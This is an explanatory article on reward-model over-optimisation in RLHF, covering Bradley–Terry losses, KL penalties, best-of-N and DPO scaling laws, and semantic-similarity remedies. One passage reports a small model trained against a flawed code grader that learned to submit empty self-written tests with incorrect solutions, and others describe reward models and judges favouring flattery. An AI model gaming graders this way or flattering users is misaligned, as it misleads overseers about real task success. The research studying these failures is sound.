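# Reward-model over-optimisation and the use of semantic scores to regularise learned rewards

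## How preferences become a reward, and how the reward is used

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers train it on human preferences, usually choices between two answers. They then train a second model, which will write or draw for users, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), applied an early version to summaries of Reddit posts, and ChatGPT later made the method famous.

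Developers ask for comparisons because for many tasks nobody can write down what a good answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhymed verses about a fish who finds new joys every day in a small bowl, and the other wrote about a fish with three seconds of memory. A reader can pick one even though no fact settles which is better. For mathematics and code, developers have largely switched to programs that check the answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, because a written list of criteria rewards only what its writers thought to include.

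### From one comparison to a score

Before collecting preferences, developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers so that it responds to requests. The fine-tuned model is called the reference policy. A policy here is a model treated as a rule that assigns a probability, π(y|x), to each possible answer y to a prompt x. A person then reads two goldfish poems, A and B, and picks A. The label records only that choice, without the reason for it and usually without how strongly the person preferred A.

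People disagree about such choices, even under good conditions. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A usable model of preference therefore has to give probabilities. The standard choice is one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that A's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If we write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, the model becomes

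P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The reward margin is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. A margin of 1 gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, so these margins correspond to odds of about 2.7 to 1 and 20 to 1.

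To build the reward model, developers usually start from a copy of the reference policy and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a single number. They then adjust the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The last column below gives the size of the loss's slope, which is how strongly training pushes towards a larger margin.

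| Reward margin | Probability of the observed choice | Loss | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

### What the loss fixes, and what it leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a quantity that depends on the prompt. So a score of 4 for a goldfish poem and 2 for an explanation of income tax does not mean the poem is better. Developers can choose by convention which score counts as zero. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted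 their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly (the pairs are then separable), doubling all its rewards doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. This is true however large the rewards already are, so no finite set of rewards minimises the loss, although the gradient towards larger margins shrinks as the margins grow.

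Disagreement among readers would stop the margin from growing. If 73 people in 100 chose poem A and 27 chose poem B, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of almost exactly 1, because any further increase would add more loss on the 27 than it removed on the 73. But when a pair has only one label, its margin is limited only by similar pairs with contrary labels. The margin on the goldfish pair may then depend as much on the length of training as on how much better the reader thought A was. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

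*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough labelled comparisons, the fitted reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. But the error bound loosens as the preference probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the size of the reward margin is least reliable when one answer is strongly preferred. The paper therefore recommends comparing answers whose rewards are fairly close.

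### Putting the preferences to use

**Reinforcement learning.** The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In one common variant, which Baldo and colleagues use, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's mean and lowers the rest. The usual objective, in full, is to find the policy π that maximises

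E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A policy that always returns one poem, to which the reference policy gave a probability of 1 in 100, has moved log 100, or 4.6 nats. Each nat lowers the objective by β.

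Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, which matters because optimising a reward model can lower quality. Human judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate examples.

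The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either goldfish poem, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The optimal policy then favours A by e², about 7 to 1, when β = 0.5, and by e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, when β = 0.1. Raising the margin from 1 to 3 at β = 0.5 increases the odds from about 7 to about 400. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, because the margins, which the loss constrains only loosely, determine how far the policy moves from the reference.

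Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. In one of Lambert's examples, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the user would get the first. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every reward has no effect. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, a procedure called rejection sampling.

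Selection also moves the output away from the reference policy, by an amount measured with the KL divergence. Researchers commonly took this divergence to equal log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, under a reward that favours 1. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the actual divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is close to right for long texts, where drawing the same answer twice is improbable, as long as N is not too large. Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-N beats a single draw from the reference policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4.

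**Direct preference optimisation.** DPO does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as we subtract one reward from another. Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves

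loss = −log σ(β · log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)]),

which one can minimise by adjusting the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. At β = 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as probable has an implicit reward of 0.23. A margin of 1 requires the odds between A and B to shift by the same factor of 22,000 as before. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a text is a product over its words: across a hundred-word poem it comes to about 10% per word.

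DPO inherits the endless push on separable pairs. Its loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so training can reduce it by lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert describes this as a core issue with the method. The lost probability must go to other answers, possibly ones that no labeller saw. DPO in its usual form would not detect this shift because it trains on a fixed set of answers and draws no new ones from the changing policy, as *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains.

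### Embeddings and cosine similarity

One can also measure how close two texts are in meaning, without any preference labels. The usual tool is an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Some networks place images and texts in the same space, so one can compare a picture with its caption. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

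Suppose the request for a goldfish poem has the embedding (2, 2, 1), poem A has (1, 2, 2), poem B has (2, 1, 2), and a recipe for bread has (1, −2, 2). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To get it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|).

Each of these vectors has length 3, since the squares of its components sum to 9. For the prompt and poem A, the products of the components are 2, 4 and 2, which sum to 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 9, gives a similarity of 0.89. For the prompt and the recipe, the sum is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so an embedding of (2, 4, 4) would score the same as poem A.

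Poem B also scores 0.89 against the prompt, and the two poems score 0.89 against each other. A semantic score can therefore easily rule out the recipe, but it can't be used to choose between the poems. Something similar seems to hold in real preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the similarity scores of chosen and rejected answers overlapped strongly, so similarity alone was a poor guide to which answer people preferred. Two embedding models can also give different similarities for the same pair of texts.

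### What else the labels carry

Preference labels record which answer won but not why, and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) traces this limitation into the reward models fitted to them. If the chosen answers are longer on average, a reward model that rewards length will have a lower loss, whether or not anyone was choosing for length. A feature that raises an answer's reward without making the answer better is an artefact. Length is the standard example, and flattery is another. Both are hard to remove cleanly because they are partly informative. A longer summary may well cover more, and a user who is right deserves agreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of their largest model's advantage over the model that had only imitated examples.

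The labels themselves often favour longer or more flattering answers only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that chosen answers are on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. For flattery, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claims. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's set of crowdworkers' choices), 8.6 points in public votes on Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena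 and slightly negative in Community Alignment, so its size depends a good deal on who labels the answers and what they are asked.

Models that judge answers can favour features such as sycophancy and jargon more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares human and model choices on answers altered to contain one such feature. Language models acting as judges favoured the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, against about 50% for humans. The four reward models in the study over-valued jargon and vague statements. They came closest to human preferences on structured formatting, but were still off by about 15%.

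## Over-optimisation: what it is and how it is measured

Over-optimisation is the stage of training or selection at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The proxy is the score that developers optimise, usually a reward model's output. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for, such as the choices of human judges. Detecting over-optimisation therefore requires measuring both rewards on the same answers at successive points during optimisation. A developer who tracks only the reward model's score will see it rise throughout and can't tell when the answers began to get worse.

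Definitions of over-optimisation vary slightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also counts cases in which quality levels off, whereas *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) counts only cases in which it falls. The difference matters in practice because a plateau wastes computing time, while a fall makes the product worse.

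### Reward hacking, overfitting and plain inaccuracy

Reward hacking is the wider term for any gain in reward by means the designers did not intend, including gains from hand-written graders. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems whose grader had a known flaw. The grader accepted a test function written by the model itself if it ran without raising an error, so a function that tested nothing earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution. The model never exploited this flaw before training. After standard training, 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt combined such a function with an incorrect solution.

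Over the same training, the share of problems the model really solved rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The model was hacking its reward in half of its responses, but the gold reward either stayed flat or rose, so this is reward hacking without over-optimisation, at least between those two endpoints.

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind, which held-out data will show. Over-optimisation can occur without overfitting. A reward model can predict preferences equally well on training and held-out pairs and still misjudge the unfamiliar answers that a policy learns to write. The policy may also generalise well, in the sense that it earns high proxy rewards on new prompts, even though its answers are poor. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relate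 the two through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They treat overfitting as the special case of this law in which the measure is a score on a finite sample.

An inaccurate reward model need not lead to over-optimisation either. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an answer whose proxy reward is c above the average then has an expected gold reward of

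c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

above the average. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better, and one that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. Half of the apparent gain is an illusion, but harder selection always helps. The gold reward can fall only if the noise has some other shape, or if the errors get systematically worse as the answers move away from those in the training data.

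Gao and colleagues expect the second explanation to account for most of the decline. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy can then lengthen its answers well past the point where this was true. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar error in a real reward model. They took human-written summaries from a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, presumably because many other Reddit posts do ask for advice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 74.5% of the time.

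### The summarisation curve of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when a policy follows such a reward model too far. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Under light optimisation the summaries improved. Under heavier optimisation the labellers' preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. (The same thing happened with ROUGE, an older automatic score based on word overlap.)

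Policies trained with a weaker penalty moved much further from their starting point. Three policies trained against this reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. The curve extended to a policy with a KL divergence of 250.

This is the most direct kind of evidence, since people judged the answers. It is also expensive, and it is hard to infer a curve's shape from a few points, each subject to disagreement among labellers.

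### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the better answer. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, keeping a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for validation. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy's answers to general instructions against each proxy, by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, while recording the gold model's score.

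They described the results with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let R be the average gold reward, counted from zero for the initial policy. Then

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β differ between the two formulas, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. In the first formula, α is the rate at which gold reward rises at the start, and β determines how quickly the gains give way to losses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

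To find the peak, set the slope to zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α / (2β), with a gold reward of α² / (4β).

(A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β · exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-N, recall the usual approximation to the divergence:

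KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (illustrative values, not fitted ones), the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 draws.

| Draws (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

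In this example, drawing 60,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward gives the user about the same quality as drawing four. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning has no such constraint on how fast the divergence grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, its gold reward peaks at d = 4.5 (a divergence of 20 nats) and returns to zero at 148 nats.

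Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and only then tested it by running the experiment up to N = 60,000. The formula predicted the gold reward well, but they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit all sizes, while β fell as the reward model grew. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on 1/β, a modest reduction in β moves the peak far. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward at the peak from 0.9 to 1.5.

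More preference data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold reward, whereas training once on four times as many gave a much higher one. Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

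Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare optimisation methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, and some small, well-aimed changes affect behaviour a great deal. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at equal average reward, human judges rated summaries from the two methods as similar in quality, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

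Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation, produced no measurable improvement in gold reward at a given divergence. They trained policies with penalties of several strengths and plotted the gold reward against the divergence reached. The runs all followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on it, which stopping early would achieve equally well. At any given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves at each update, so even the runs without a penalty had some restraint.

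Another remedy follows from the formula itself. Suppose developers stop k times along the way to collect new labels and train a new reward model, so that each stage covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The predicted gain from using k stages instead of one is βd ln k. With β = 0.2, d = 4.5 and four stages, this is 1.2, more than the whole gold reward at the original peak. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction experimentally. It is calculated from a fitted curve, and it must fail for large k because the fitted formula doesn't hold at very short distances.

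How far these results carry over to human judgement depends on the gold model, and the paper's sample of best-of-N answers gives some reason for caution. The question is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 draws, the answer that a small proxy scored highest was the correct one, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score on a single question can therefore rise and fall several times, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model can also be wrong, as when it scored the pothole definition above the correct answer. It also shares its architecture with the proxies, and Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one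 reason their results might not transfer. An artefact that both models reward would not show up as a fall in the gold curve.

### Training without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that it still over-optimises. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven settings of the constant that limits how far the policy moves. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

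For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Runs with looser limits often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-N law, fitted about as well, so these results don't favour either law.

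The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. Its loss is (margin − 1)², where the margin is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. This penalises a margin above 1 as much as one equally far below it, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

DPO is known to produce increasingly long answers, which could explain the over-optimisation, so Rafailov and colleagues repeated the 2.8-billion-parameter experiment with a length correction in the training objective. The corrected model did better when they allowed for length in the evaluation, but it still over-optimised. Its win rate rose and then fell, the decline was possibly worse, and at small divergences it did less well than the ordinary model.

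They argue that the problem arises because the preference pairs only partly determine the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with either. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore minimise the loss, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, which nearly always produce the answer nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with only one preference pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability to unseen answers.

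### How much optimisation the data will support

The 2022 formulas are hard to use in practice because developers must fit α and β for each reward model, which requires the gold reward they normally lack. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect; Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026.

They begin with a simplified model, in which a policy chooses among a large number of possible answers. The gold rewards of these answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. The preference data consist of M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from a reference policy whose choices don't depend on the rewards. The average gain in gold reward then can't exceed

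σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The first gives σ√(2K), which would hold even for someone who knew every gold reward exactly. Since √K is d, this matches the linear rise at the start of the best-of-N curve. The second comes from the number of answers in the data. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Once the policy has found the best answer that the data cover, the data provide no basis for moving further.

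The safe divergence is therefore of the order of ln(pM), so doubling the preference data adds about 0.7 nats and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3. For best-of-N, the divergence is roughly ln N − 1, so the number of draws can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The reward grows much more slowly. If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 6.9 nats and a gain of at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons support 9.2 nats and raise the maximum gain to 4.5σ, about 14% more for ten times the labelling.

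These figures are rough, partly because nobody knows p in practice, which measures how far preferences about one prompt carry over to others. The paper's guarantee of what a policy can achieve also uses p√M instead of the upper limit's pM, which lowers 6.9 nats to about 1.2 in the example with 100,000 comparisons. The theory doesn't predict a fall in gold reward, because the proxy in the proof is the average gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising that harder can't make the true average worse. It explains why gains must stop, but the evidence that losses follow comes from experiments with trained reward models.

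Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N selection reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, but a line in ln M explained almost as much (99.0%). Lines in √M and M explained 80% and 57%. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, √(ln M) explained about 95 to 96% of the variation, and ln M did marginally better for the smallest proxy.

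There is good evidence that the best achievable gold reward grows very slowly with the amount of data. The evidence for the safe-divergence rule is weaker, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not its position. The authors also used no human judges and did not train a policy. They used only best-of-N and a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. Real reinforcement learning uses more divergence for the same gain, so a limit in nats that suits best-of-N may well be too strict for it.

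The upper limit holds for every way of using the M comparisons, so within this model a change to the training loss can bring a policy closer to the limit but never above it. Raising the limit requires new information about quality. A semantic score could provide this, since it doesn't come from the preference labels, but only if it helps identify which answers are better.

### What a remedy has to show

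A test of a remedy for over-optimisation should plot gold reward or human judgement against optimisation pressure, with and without the remedy. The pressure can be the number of draws, the KL divergence or, for DPO, a range of settings and checkpoints. The plot should continue past the point where the curve without the remedy turns down. If that curve never turns down, the experiment hasn't produced the failure that the remedy is meant to prevent.

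Comparing runs only at the end of training can mislead, because any method that makes the policy change more slowly will look good if the untreated run is already well past its peak. The KL penalty could pass such a test, even though Gao and colleagues found that it did no more than early stopping. A real improvement gives a higher gold reward at the same divergence, under the same optimisation method, or a higher peak gold reward. The gold measure also has to be independent of the method being tested. If a study trains a policy to stay close to the prompt in meaning and then judges the answers with a similar score, a good result is almost guaranteed.

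Many studies instead report how often a reward model picks the preferred answer on a fixed benchmark. This accuracy helps rule out reward models that do no better than chance, but it is weaker evidence about over-optimisation. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a feature that the reward model greatly overrates. Such answers appear in about 0.2% of random pairs, so they hardly affect accuracy. Yet best-of-N with 1,000 draws will find at least one of them 63% of the time, and will then return one. Accuracy also depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning is affected by the size of the margin.

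A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed answers can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on the policy's answers, which change during training. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers on 70.8% of pairs written by a model that had only imitated examples, but on only 62.3% of pairs written by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Part of this drop must come from the second set of pairs being harder to judge, because labellers also agreed with one another less often on it (60.4%, down from 68.6%).

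Direct comparisons have found little evidence that a reward model's accuracy predicts results after optimisation. Gao and colleagues expected reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs to withstand optimisation equally well, but found only weak evidence for this. Rafailov and colleagues compared the accuracy of the implicit reward in DPO and related methods with the policy's win rate, and found no discernible relationship among models of the same size.

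## Why a semantic score might help: the argument and its premises

Several groups have proposed using a semantic score, such as the cosine similarity between a prompt and an answer, to steer a learned reward or the training that uses it. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Much of a reward model's error lies in features that have little to do with the prompt, such as length or a flattering tone.
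2. Some score, computed without preference labels, tracks whether an answer addresses the prompt and is blind to those features.
3. Building that score into training makes the reward pay less for them.
4. The benefit survives when a policy searches for high-scoring answers.

A semantic score is attractive because it might correct many artefacts at once. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that earlier corrections either target a single bias or assume a simple linear relation. Correcting one artefact can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model while subtracting a penalty for length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty,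 so the penalty caused both effects.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead try to strengthen the link between the reward and what the prompt asks for. They assume that an answer's embedding is the sum of a part that comes from the prompt's intention and a part that comes from artefacts unrelated to the prompt. A score that recovers only the first part would then be unaffected by any artefact, including those nobody has thought of.

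### How far reward models neglect the prompt

Each pair of answers usually appears in the training data under only one prompt, so a reward model can fit the labels well by judging the answers alone. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, does this. They took answer pairs from its training data, replaced the prompts with random others, and recomputed the reward margins. The new margins still centred on the original values, so on average the model favoured the same answer by about the same amount even when the prompt was unrelated.

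Mao and colleagues split each margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two answers, and a prompt-related remainder. If Δr(x) is the margin under prompt x, the prompt-free part m is the number for which

average over prompts of σ(Δr(x) − m) = 1/2.

Subtracting m from the margin makes the two answers equally likely to be preferred, on average across prompts. The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to lead to those two answers. Suppose three prompts have equal weight, and the margin is 3 under the original prompt and 2 and 1 under the others. Then m = 2, because σ(1), σ(0) and σ(−1) average to one half, so only 1 of the original margin of 3 depends on the prompt.

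A large prompt-free part is not necessarily an error, since a clear and accurate answer deserves some credit under almost any prompt. To test whether it does harm, Mao and colleagues built a training set in which the preferred answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free margin soon tracked length. They then trained a second reward model, giving priority to pairs with small prompt-free margins. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of fixed answer pairs, was 55.8%, against 50.6% with ordinary training. On 300,000 pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, the same change raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 72% to 82%. The method uses no semantic score, but the results suggest that much of what reward models learn about answers in isolation is error.

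The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. With a strong policy, best-of-16 selection solved 66.5% of problems on average, and 66.1% when they deleted the question from the reward model's input. But a single draw solved 64.4%, so the reward model added little in either case.

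Their results with a weaker policy are more informative. A single sampled solution was correct for 24.8% of problems, and best-of-8 selection raised this to 35.2%. Deleting the question from the reward model's input reduced accuracy to 32.2%, so about 70% of the gain remained. Swapping in the wrong question reduced it to 24.0%, slightly worse than no selection. The swap would have had no effect on a reward model that ignored the question. Deletion probably had little effect because a worked solution usually restates most of the problem.

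*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the premise. They scored each answer under its own prompt and four random ones. Five of their reward models scored between 88% and 99% of answers highest under the correct prompt, where chance would give 20%. A random prompt lowered the reward by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. When they replaced each answer with a fixed polite reply, the correct prompt scored highest only as often as expected by chance, so the effect depended on the match between prompt and answer.

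These findings are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the reward of one answer, while Mao and colleagues measured the difference in reward between two. If a wrong prompt lowers both answers' rewards by 3, the difference stays the same. Reward models therefore seem good at detecting that an answer belongs to another prompt, but much worse at using the prompt to choose between two answers.

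*RMGAP* (2026) tests that choice directly. It starts with four answers in different styles and adds a prompt to suit each one. For a definition of armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would be right about half the time, because each answer is best under one prompt and worse under the others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right on 70% of these pairs, although it gave 99% of answers their highest score under the correct prompt in *Poolwise*. An older Skywork model was right on 65%.

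So the first premise holds in a restricted form. This is a problem for the remedy, because embeddings are best at detecting a change of topic, which reward models already detect well. All four answers about armed robbery are on topic, and it would be hard to tell from a coarse measure of similarity which one suits the teenagers.

### What a label-free score can measure

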